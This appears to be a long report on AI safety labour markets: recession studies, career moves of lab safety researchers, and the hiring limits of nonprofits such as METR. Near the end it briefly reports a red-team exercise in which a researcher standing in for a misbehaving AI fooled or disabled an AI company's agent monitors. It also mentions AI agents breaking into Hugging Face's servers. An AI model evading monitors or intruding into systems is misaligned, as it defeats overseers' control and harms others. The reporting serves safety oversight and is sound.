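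A donor-funded safety nonprofit has a public purpose, like a school, but its finances can be closer to a startup's, especially if its donors' money is in AI shares. Applicants therefore have good reason to ask how many months of salaries it has in the bank. On this evidence, experienced applicants would be the most likely to turn down a nonprofit with low reserves.

Government institutes are more like Florida's schools. Nagler and colleagues cite earlier research showing that more people seek public-sector jobs in the United States, and teaching jobs in Norway, during downturns. But public funding can also fall. Employment in US local public education has risen in most recessions, but it fell in those of 1980 to 1982 and in the one that began in late 2007. Teachers who started between 1980 and 1982 were no better than average, which fits the idea that schools attract better people only when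 their budgets hold up. Those who started in the 2008–09 school year were about 0.2 standard deviations better than average, perhaps because they took their jobs before the worst cuts. Two episodes are too few to settle whether schools need stable budgets to attract better teachers.

### Whether people stay after the recovery

Independent organizations would gain little if researchers moved to them only until the labs started hiring again. Oyer's *The Making of an Investment Banker* (2008) is the best-known evidence on whether such moves last. It surveyed Stanford business school graduates from the classes of 1960 to 1997 and compared those who graduated into strong and weak stock markets. According to the school's summary of the research (Stanford GSB, 2010), 26 percent of students who graduated two years before the 1987 stock market crash became investment bankers, compared with 17 percent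 of those who graduated two years after it.

Oyer found that students who graduated in boom years were still more likely to be bankers much later. The first job itself was probably the reason, since the state of the market in a student's final year has little to do with whether that student would make a good banker. Oyer concluded that circumstances largely make people into bankers. The boom-year graduates also earned far more over their lifetimes, by $2 million to $6 million in Stanford's summary and by about $1.5 million to $5 million in the published article, as Nagler and colleagues cite it. The estimates rely on self-reported salaries.

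If safety research works the same way, even a short hiring freeze could have a lasting effect. A doctoral student who would have joined Anthropic might take a university job instead and still be there ten years later. Another might go to a hedge fund and never return to safety research.

Oyer's results may overstate how long people would stay in a lower-paid job. His bankers were already in one of the best-paid careers open to them, so they had little financial reason to leave. People who take a public job because of a recession often get better offers once it ends. Böhm and Watzinger found signs of this among the economists. Those who had applied to a doctoral program in a recession were about 3 percentage points less likely to stay in academia after graduating, and nearly 6 points less likely if they came from a top-six department. The pattern was weaker when Böhm and Watzinger used unemployment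 instead of official recession dates to measure the economy.

The advantage of Florida's recession teachers also faded with time. Taken literally, the estimates imply that it would disappear after about 25 years, though Nagler and colleagues warn that the figure depends heavily on their assumptions. In another London School of Economics article, *Stable sectors may benefit from recessions by recruiting more talented workers* (2014), Böhm and Watzinger report that a substantial number of the graduates who entered academia because of a recession stayed for the next 15 years. So the employers kept many of their recession recruits but tended to lose the ones with the best alternatives.

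After a recovery, the best alternative for lab researchers would often be another lab, so a nonprofit that hired during a slump might lose its strongest recruits within a few years, just as they had learned to lead projects. It would still have had several years of their work.

Hombert and Matray (2021), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, used payroll records that link workers to their employers to study the French technology boom of the late 1990s. About a third of the skilled people who started work during the boom joined the information and communication technology sector. Those who joined it started out earning 5 percent more than similar people in other sectors, but 15 years later they earned 6 percent less.

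The gap was concentrated in scientific and technical jobs, and the 2019 version of the paper attributes it to skills that went out of date quickly. Three other explanations did not account for it: that the sector had attracted weaker workers, that these workers had lost their jobs more often, and that demand for the sector's services had stayed low.

Some skills people learn at an AI lab may also go out of date quickly, such as using one company's training software or working with one generation of models. If so, a researcher's lab experience might be most useful to an outside evaluator in the first year or two after the researcher leaves. Waiting several years for a share price to recover could make the researcher less valuable to both kinds of employer. This is speculation, and safety researchers also learn lasting skills, such as how to design an experiment.

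The French study cannot show how many of these workers later moved into public service. Its records cover only private-sector employees, according to cascad's *Execution Report*, an outside check of the study's data and code. Someone who left a software company for a government laboratory would disappear from the records.

### People starting out and people already employed

Most of this evidence is about people choosing a first job or a new career. The economists who graduated in a recession had no unvested shares, team or manager to leave behind, so they simply chose among the offers they had. A hiring freeze at the labs would put next year's doctoral graduates in much the same position.

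Unlike graduates, current lab staff would have to weigh a nonprofit's offer against what they would lose by resigning. A recession can change the choices of thousands of graduates without persuading many employed people to resign. It may even make employed people less willing to resign, since another job would be harder to find if the new one went badly.

The Florida teachers are a partial exception, because half were older than 28 when they started teaching and so had time to do other work first. The effect of a recession was stronger among these late starters. Among people who started before 25, it was weak and could have been due to chance. Nagler and colleagues suggest that people who come to teaching in mid-career pay more attention to what other employers are offering. The stronger effect among late starters is the best sign in these studies that a downturn can bring established workers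 into public-interest jobs.

This evidence falls well short of showing that employed people resign to teach. A 35-year-old who became a teacher in 1991 might have quit an office job, lost one, or been at home with children. The change was also easy to make, because in recent decades almost any college graduate could start teaching in Florida on a temporary certificate after passing one exam.

The AngelList records probably cover both employed and unemployed people. Their main strength is that they track the same person over time, which means the shift can't have come entirely from cautious job seekers joining the site. But everyone in the study was already looking for work. A lab researcher who never opens a job site could have reacted to the same news by deciding to stay in their job.

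Of these studies, *Do Household Wealth Shocks Affect Productivity?* (Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend, 2021) covers the situation closest to a fall in the value of lab equity. It followed inventors who already had good research jobs through the US housing crash of 2008. It compared people who worked for the same company and lived in the same metropolitan area but whose houses had lost different amounts of value, so the main difference between them was how much of their own wealth they had lost.

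The inventors who suffered larger losses became less productive, and their inventions were worth less to their companies. Moves to less innovative companies or positions did not explain the decline. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Economic Insecurity Affect Employee Innovation?* (2017), also found that these inventors' work became less adventurous. They were less likely to patent in areas new to their companies, and their patents combined ideas from fewer fields.

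A collapse in the price of lab shares could affect safety research in a similar way. A researcher who has just lost most of her savings may stay in her job but choose a project that is sure to produce results by her next performance review. The field would lose some of its riskier work, and a count of departures would not capture that loss. The same could happen at a nonprofit if a former lab employee had counted on her shares to supplement her salary.

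The inventors' output fell most among those who had little equity in their houses before the crash and among those with few other job options. The authors think fear of defaulting on a mortgage was the likely cause. Someone whose $3 million of shares loses half its value still has $1.5 million, whereas someone with a large mortgage can owe more than the house is worth after the same fall. The inventors' experience therefore applies best to lab employees who borrowed heavily expecting their shares to keep rising, and less well to researchers whom several other employers would like to hire.

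### Applying the results to safety researchers

Each group went through something that resembles one of the events that could happen at the labs, but none is a close match.

| Group studied | Career stage | Closest event at the labs | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida teachers | Starting to teach, some after other work | Hiring freeze | The pay gap was much smaller |
| PhD economists | Mostly starting out | Hiring freeze | Business jobs became scarcer but did not disappear |
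| AngelList users | Mixed | General layoff, or fear of one | Searches and applications are not job moves |
| Stanford MBAs | Starting out after business school | Hiring freeze | The comparison is between banking and all other careers |
| French technology workers | Starting out during a boom | Slump after rapid growth | The records omit public employers |
| Inventors | Already employed | Large fall in equity | Mortgage debt made the losses more dangerous |

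The pay gap is the biggest obstacle to applying the results on teachers to AI safety researchers. Florida's average teacher earned $46,583 in the 2012–13 school year, while the median American with a bachelor's degree earned $59,488 in 2010. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but a typical graduate seems to have given up roughly a fifth of their pay to teach. Nagler and colleagues estimate that a recession lowered what graduates could earn elsewhere by between $2,379 and $7,140 a year. A drop of that size, together with the greater risk of unemployment, was apparently enough to change who became a teacher.

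In the earlier worked example, the lab researcher would still take a 29 percent pay cut by moving to a top-paying nonprofit after a 70 percent fall in the share price. It would take a crash like that to reduce her pay cut to roughly what would-be teachers face in an ordinary year. The studies give little reason to expect more than a few researchers to move after a modest fall in equity.

When pay falls, safety researchers who joined a lab to do good have less reason to leave than office workers who wanted to teach. If they lose their jobs, however, the same motive could push them towards nonprofits, universities and government institutes, because few other employers would let them continue the work. A laid-off banker, by contrast, can apply to hundreds of other finance firms. It is therefore risky to predict the effects of a general layoff from the modest movements in a normal recession.

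The economists are probably the best guide to what new graduates would do, because they were highly trained, many of them cared about research for its own sake, and business offered them more money. In a typical recession, about 63 of every 100 stayed in academia, compared with 60 otherwise. This shift could be larger in AI safety, because a hiring freeze at all the labs would remove the most attractive private employers, whereas recessions only made business jobs harder to get. If the freeze affected only the labs, technology companies and trading firms could still absorb many of the graduates.

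The three percent figure for economists would amount to only 3 to 12 of the 100 to 400 safety researchers now at the labs. In a group that small, one respected team leader who resigned and took five colleagues along could matter more than the average response to a recession. The studies of teachers and economists cannot show this effect because they average over thousands of people who mostly made their choices separately.

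Some cases more closely resemble cuts at AI companies, such as Microsoft's closure of its Silicon Valley research lab in 2014 and the US government's efforts to recruit laid-off technology workers. But they involve particular employers and lack the comparison groups that make the recession studies convincing. The most direct evidence on safety researchers is where individuals have gone after leaving AI companies. Almost all of them left while other labs were still hiring, so a larger share would probably go to independent organizations if no lab would hire them.

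## Career records: where safety researchers went when they left AI companies

Hardly any safety researchers have lost a job because an AI company needed to save money. The closest cases involve AI ethics teams, which work on problems in existing products, such as biased or abusive output, rather than the dangers of more advanced systems.

### Job losses from cost-cutting

In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off about half of its 7,500 employees, including most of a team that studied whether the site's algorithms treated some groups of users unfairly. The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI models. Kristian Lum, who led research on the team, went to the University of Chicago and later to Google DeepMind. Luca Belli held fellowships at the University of California, Berkeley, and at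 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which cut staff in 2025.

All three went first to nonprofits, universities or government, perhaps because several technology companies were shrinking their ethics teams that winter. They were also among the best-known people on the team, so they may have had offers their colleagues did not.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020, according to the newsletter Platformer. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven, and most of the others transferred to different teams at Microsoft. The company laid off the remaining members in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

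In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, affecting people whose skills were closer to those of technical safety researchers. It kept hiring for the group building its next models and encouraged laid-off staff to apply for other jobs at the company. Yuandong Tian, a research director who was laid off, co-founded an AI company. He did not work mainly on safety, but his case suggests that someone who can study and train large models has good commercial options after a layoff while the rest of the industry is growing.

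### Team closures at a growing company

OpenAI has closed several safety teams during its years of fastest growth. In May 2024 it dissolved Superalignment, a team it had set up a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. The company said it was integrating the team's work into its other research groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across other departments.

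In October 2024 OpenAI broke up a team that advised on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In February 2026 it also broke up Mission Alignment, a small team meant to keep the company true to its stated purpose. In both cases other departments took over the work or the people.

The preparedness team seems to have followed the same pattern. Constantin reports that senior staff in existing teams now handle its work, each covering one kind of risk, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI disputes that the team was closed, but not that its work is now divided this way.

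Three people who led OpenAI's preparedness team stayed at the company when they gave up the post, which also shows how a growing company can absorb its own staff. Aleksander Mądry moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an intern on a healthcare team the following spring, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February 2026, moved to work on the safety of AI that can improve itself, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026).

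Some senior people left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, and Joshua Achiam, who had headed Mission Alignment, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). But the team closures themselves have put few people on the job market. A company cutting staff everywhere would have far fewer places to move people whose teams had closed.

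### Eight people who left OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* named eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left the company. They are the most useful group to follow because a journalist listed them before anyone knew where they would end up. All eight have since taken up other work.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Later work | Type of destination |
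|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded | New company |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment | Anthropic | Another lab |
| William Saunders | Superalignment | Anthropic | Another lab |
| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment | Anthropic, then New York University | Another lab, then a university |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | An investment fund he founded | Out of the field |
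| Ryan Lowe | Alignment research | Meaning Alignment Institute | Nonprofit |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | AI Futures Project | Nonprofit |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Policy research | Institute for Law & AI | Nonprofit |

Three of the eight researchers went to nonprofits, and none of those three had been on the Superalignment team. The other five had all been on that team. Three of them joined another lab, one started a company that aims to build very advanced AI safely, and one went into finance.

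Access to computing power may explain the difference. Research on controlling large models requires a lot of it, and Leike complained when he left OpenAI that his team had struggled to get enough. A nonprofit would have had far less. Policy researchers and forecasters mostly need time and good information, so they lose less by working outside a lab. A sample of eight is too small to confirm this explanation, but it fits the earlier argument that access to resources can matter as much as money.

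Most of these people left before OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, and OpenAI reportedly fired two of them, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, over an alleged leak. Their careers therefore show where people went after falling out with an employer, at a time when its rivals were eager to hire them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang was not about money either. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried in Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. In September its security staff asked them to unlock their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. A week later OpenAI fired all three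 in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns. It says their use of Signal, which it had not approved, was only part of the reason for the firings. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

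The researchers deny leaking anything and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR investigated how the company's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July. OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He replied that talking to METR had been his job.

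Balesni had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping AI models' written reasoning readable to people. He says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets. OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem. Because OpenAI has kept its evidence private, outsiders can't judge between these accounts.

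Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, moving to nonprofits could be harder, because people often hear about jobs through the same informal contacts they use to discuss research.

All three had come to OpenAI from independent organizations, Balesni from Apollo Research and the other two from the UK AI Security Institute. None appears to have announced a new employer by early December. A nonprofit might hesitate to hire them for fear of losing OpenAI's cooperation, but METR's experience suggests this risk is manageable. METR hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had named as the suspected leaker and who denies it. OpenAI still agreed in November to let METR staff work inside the company.

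### Leaving for independent work

Some people have left labs to join or start independent organizations. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to build a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. The team began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, and became METR in 2023. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, partly because of limits on what he could publish. He later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

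Government has also recruited from AI companies. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to the UK AI Security Institute and became its chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became the institute's chief scientist.

The most recent moves came in late summer 2026. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explained that he thinks governments will not restrain AI development while only the companies can see how fast it is moving. He wanted to show that outside checks are possible. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

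Benton left less than three months before Anthropic's listing, when its staff had a strong financial reason to stay. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. A fall in the share price would have made little difference to people like them, but it would matter more to colleagues who share their worries and have stayed.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automated development of AI (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab staff. Very few people publicly resigned over similar fears in the following months. The best known was Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and urged others to consider doing the same. He had worked on training models, not on safety.

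Benton describes safety researchers who think less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. That belief keeps people at a lab whatever the share price, unless the lab lays them off.

Moves to independent work are not always permanent. Christiano moved from the Alignment Research Center to the US government's AI institute in 2024 and was on OpenAI's board by November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

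### Moving from one lab to another

For most lab employees, the easiest alternative has been another lab. The best-known figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyzes career data. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports SignalFire's 2025 finding that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. The ratio for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic was almost eleven to one.

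These ratios cover engineers in general and may exaggerate Anthropic's appeal. If they compare numbers of people rather than rates, part of the imbalance arises because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more employees who could leave. But company size alone can't easily explain a difference that large.

Some safety researchers have moved from one AI company to another. Arthur Conmy, a senior research engineer at Google, announced in June 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on safety. Outlook Business mentioned his move in one sentence of *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*, an article mainly about better-known colleagues. One of them, the Nobel laureate John Jumper, will probably not start at Anthropic until 2027 because of a non-compete clause.

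New companies are another common choice. Investors put $23 billion into 29 new research labs in two years, according to figures from The Economist cited in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). Fewer than 35 percent of these companies had released a commercial product. They can hire researchers on the promise of future results, but only while investors are willing to wait.

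Their staff also leave quickly. Lilian Weng, formerly OpenAI's head of safety, left in November 2024 and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a company started by OpenAI's former technology chief. She left in the summer of 2026, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year, and reportedly returned to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. John Schulman, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, spent about six months at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines Lab. Staff who had come to Meta from Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for security problems, left Meta after four months.

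Money is part of the reason for this movement. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock market listing, while others worry that AI will soon do their jobs and want to earn as much as possible first. The second motive could get stronger in a downturn, because a researcher who expects only a few more years of high pay would be reluctant to spend them at a nonprofit.

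### The argument over who drained the field

People have also moved from independent organizations into labs. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

In an online discussion, Barnes disputed the suggestion that METR had used up a lot of the community's talent. She said that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical safety before joining, and that she tries not to hire people away from other good work.

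A critic replied that about half of METR's staff had been around the AI safety world for four to eight years, and named 14 people, including Barnes. Barnes answered that most of them did not count because they had been students, worked part-time, made grants or done non-technical jobs. The critic thought these people would probably have joined a related project if METR had not existed.

Barnes and the critic disagreed mostly about definitions. Barnes counted jobs that people had left, while the critic counted work they might have done instead. The critic's measure is better for judging the effect on the field but much harder to apply, since nobody knows what those people would have done.

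Barnes saw a big contrast between METR and Anthropic. She listed from memory 30 Anthropic employees who had previously worked on technical safety, and expected about two of the names to be wrong. A commenter supported her, arguing that Anthropic had greatly reduced the supply of technical safety researchers elsewhere and that Google DeepMind had probably reduced it moderately.

Barnes's list only partly supports the idea that Anthropic drained nonprofits and universities. By her breakdown, 21 of the 30 came from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine came from universities or nonprofits. Most of the experienced people on the list therefore moved from one lab to another, and some were founders of Anthropic who left OpenAI together around the end of 2020.

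The nine may be the most likely to go back in a downturn, because they have already worked for the kinds of employer that would be hiring. A nonprofit would be a bigger change for the 21. They might also move in groups. Barnes's list includes Leike and at least three people who had worked with him on Superalignment, including Saunders, but it doesn't show whether they followed him or made the same choice independently.

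Another comment in the discussion ranked METR and Apollo Research right after the labs as places where people had gone to work. Barnes pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute was much larger. Independent organizations also hire from one another, as when METR hired Greenblatt from Redwood. Such moves can put people in more useful jobs, but they don't increase the number of people in the field.

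### Counting the people who can be traced

The next table covers safety researchers who left a frontier lab in 2022 or later and whose next work is public. It lists each person under their first known type of destination. It leaves out Twitter and Microsoft because their teams did not work mainly on advanced AI.

| First known destination | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Another lab | Conmy, Izmailov, Leike, Saunders, Scandinaro, Schulman | 6 |
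| New company | Sutskever, Weng | 2 |
| Nonprofit or independent research | Barnes, Benton, Brundage, Engels, Kokotajlo, Lowe, O'Keefe | 7 |
| Government | Irving, Leung | 2 |
| University | None | 0 |
| Out of the field | Aschenbrenner | 1 |

Half of these 18 people went to independent organizations or independent research. That share is almost certainly too high for lab safety researchers as a whole, because well-publicized departures are more likely to be recorded. Someone who gives up a fortune to hold AI companies to account will often publish an essay about it, and newspapers will report it, while someone who moves from one lab's safety team to another's may only update a LinkedIn page.

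Barnes's list, which she made from memory and which covers only one company, has 21 people from other labs' safety teams. Only two of them, Leike and Saunders, are in the table. Adding the other 19 would bring the total to 37 and lower the independent share from a half to about a quarter. This correction is too large in one respect, because several of the 19 left their old labs before 2022. It is also one-sided, because nobody has made a similar list of former lab staff at nonprofits and government institutes.

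The table probably misses most of the safety researchers who left. SignalFire's retention figures, given earlier, imply that the labs lost roughly 11 to 20 percent of new employees a year. If safety researchers leave at similar rates, a workforce of 100 to 400 would lose about 10 to 80 people a year. The table lists 18 people over almost five years. The labs' safety teams were smaller in 2022, and safety researchers may be more loyal than engineers, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap.

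People who give up safety research are probably the hardest to track. Aschenbrenner is in the table because he was already well known, but a less prominent researcher who joined a trading firm would go unnoticed. Some widely reported resignations are also hard to classify. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, both resigned with public warnings, according to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*. Sharma wrote that he hoped to study poetry. The table omits both because Sharma's plan is unconfirmed and Hitzig's next job is unclear.

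The lack of universities in the table may also be misleading. Izmailov went to Anthropic before joining a university, and the people from Twitter's ethics team found university posts soon after their layoffs. Academic hiring follows an annual calendar, so a researcher who leaves a lab in the spring may work somewhere else first.

### From a boom to a downturn

Almost everyone in these records could have gone to another lab, so those who chose nonprofits had strong reasons. They probably resemble the people who would move to nonprofits first in a downturn, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many others would follow.

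Of the eight who left OpenAI in 2024, three went to nonprofits and four joined other labs or started a company with investors' money. If neither of those last two options had existed, some of the four might have gone to nonprofits too, so the number at nonprofits could have been anywhere from three to seven. The career records can't narrow that range because they can't show how many of the four would have gone to ordinary technology companies or finance instead.

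The records also give little evidence about whether the jobs would exist. Benton joined METR while AI companies' valuations were near their peak and nonprofits were expanding. If several dozen people had applied in the same month, some would have been rejected, and their careers would look different.

A downturn would also weaken the case for staying at a lab to influence it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that safety-minded employees have unusual power because skilled AI researchers are scarce and hard to replace. If a dozen threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate. A lab already planning layoffs might let them go. Some employees who now think they do more good inside a lab would have less reason to stay, though they might also keep quiet to protect their jobs.

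The cost-cutting cases come closest to these conditions, but their outcomes differed. The ethics researchers from Twitter found work in nonprofits, universities and government when companies had few jobs for people like them. Tian, who lost his job at Meta while investors were putting large sums into AI, started a company. Technical safety researchers have skills more like Tian's, but if AI companies cut back generally, they would face a job market more like the Twitter team's.

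## Interviews and hiring data: how many people safety nonprofits could take on

A safety nonprofit's absorptive capacity is the number of new researchers it can pay, supervise and equip for useful work in a given time. It depends on money for salaries, experienced people to guide newcomers, projects worth doing, and access to AI models and the computing power to study them.

The tightest of the four limits sets the total:

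absorptive capacity = the smallest of (people it can pay, people it can supervise, people its projects can use, people it can equip)

Suppose a nonprofit has money for 20 new researchers, enough experienced staff to supervise 6, projects for 10 and computing power for 12. It can take on 6. Doubling its budget would not change that number. Adding a team leader might raise it to 10, at which point the nonprofit would run out of projects. In real organizations these limits are less separate, because an experienced researcher often arrives with a project in mind and so increases both the supervision and the projects available.

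### Too few people to supervise the rest

The most direct evidence on which hiring limit is tightest comes from MATS Research, which runs a training program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, for-profit safety organizations, government bodies and foundations.

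Technical organizations said they lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Many talented juniors want to enter the field, but each senior researcher can guide only a few before the quality of the work suffers, even when the organization has the money to hire more. Employers therefore choose people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction.

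Safety nonprofits also want strong evidence about each candidate, because a bad hire takes up supervision time they can't spare. They most trust their own experience of working with the candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they know. They give little weight to praise from a professor. Some interviewees thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance.

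Former lab staff would have an advantage here. Many of them have published with people at nonprofits or worked with them at a previous job, so a hiring manager could learn more from two phone calls to people who have worked with them than from reading applications.

Organizations mostly wanted people who can run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, but most of the technical ones expected people who come up with new approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. Senior engineers already get more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. For policy jobs, the main shortage was of people with both subject knowledge and experience inside government.

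Some larger organizations had people ready to supervise but could not get approval for more posts because of an internal rule about headcount.

Teichman describes the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He gives no number of vacancies, so nobody can estimate from the interviews how many people the field could hire. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and it interviewed fewer people about policy than about technical work. MATS also trains researchers and depends on donations, so it has an interest in how the field sees its talent needs. But its program mostly produces junior people, so a shortage of senior people is a slightly awkward finding for MATS and therefore more believable.

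A reader asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in an earlier MATS report (2024) against what happened next. Nobody had done so formally, but the reply was that the predictions seemed to point in the right direction.

A separate review from late April 2026 reached a similar conclusion about technical research. It drew on about three years of posts and documents on hiring in AI safety, and on conversations with several people in the field. The review found plenty of programs for young researchers but too few senior people to mentor them. Research managers were especially hard to find, although a good manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher.

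The review also reports that nonprofits struggle to find senior operations staff, a shortage that the interviews with research leads could easily miss. These staff organize recruitment, contracts and the systems a growing team relies on, so one capable head of operations may allow an organization to hire several more researchers. If the labs cut hiring, some experienced operations managers would probably become available too, though the review suggests that many business managers lack the interest in AI safety that nonprofits look for.

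Because the review relies partly on the MATS interviews, the two should not count as independent confirmation. Its author admits large gaps. Some sources were old or unreliable, and many did not define "research", which could cover legal and policy work as well as technical work. There was little recent public information about policy jobs, and no systematic data on whether the field lacks leaders and founders.

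### METR has money and wants people

METR, an evaluation nonprofit, is the best-documented case. In August 2026 many news sites repeated the claim that it could not find enough staff even at half a million dollars a year. The claim came from a Business Insider report based on a visit to METR's Berkeley office. Business Insider reported that METR had around 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

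金融界's Chinese-language article *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reports more of the interviews. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said she would ideally make the team many times larger. She said METR could raise the money, but a shortage of suitable people held it back. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, and that he would be delighted if the whole field grew tenfold.

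METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, gives a more positive account of its recruitment. It attributes a run of good hires to "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors. The hires included researchers from top doctoral programs, contractors who became full-time employees, and an experienced chief operating officer. The two accounts can both be true if METR gets many applications but few from people who could lead a project in their first months. METR can also hire well and still want to grow much faster.

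Barnes holds back from hiring partly because she is reluctant to take people away from other good safety work. That concern wouldn't apply to someone a lab had just laid off.

METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but METR can't match the labs' equity. A fall in the value of lab shares would therefore narrow the pay gap. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more lab employees might join if regulation gave outside evaluators a settled role, even though they would receive no shares.

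METR's finances have improved greatly in a year. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. Business Standard reports that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months.

At a rough estimate of $700,000 a year per employee, which is the top salary plus about 40 percent for benefits, offices and equipment, METR's 35 people would cost $24.5 million a year, and $71 million would pay for them for almost three years. If METR could suddenly hire enough people to double in size, the same sum would last about 17 months. These estimates are pessimistic because most of the staff cost less than $700,000, and METR also has other donors. But Barnes was describing an organization of 35 when she said that people are the constraint. At 100 people, money could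 easily become the tighter limit.

METR is also unusually well funded and well known. A nonprofit of eight people that pays $150,000 may be short of both money and supervisors, but no comparable public account of hiring at such a nonprofit exists.

### Access to the labs' systems

Some safety research needs only a laptop and a model that anyone can download or rent, but other work depends on things that exist only inside a lab. For example, a company runs the software that monitors its own AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) on private servers. An outsider who has never seen the code can only guess how well it would catch an agent trying to avoid detection.

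METR tested such monitoring software in the spring of 2026, when one of its researchers spent several weeks working inside Anthropic. Acting in place of a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and planning would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so current AI models would find it very hard to do the same.

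The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks outsiders need to investigate an accident. They should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior, read complete records of what the models did, and interview the company's staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants outside evaluators to see the private information and publish their conclusions.

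According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly criticize these redactions but may not reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators get less. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one part of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

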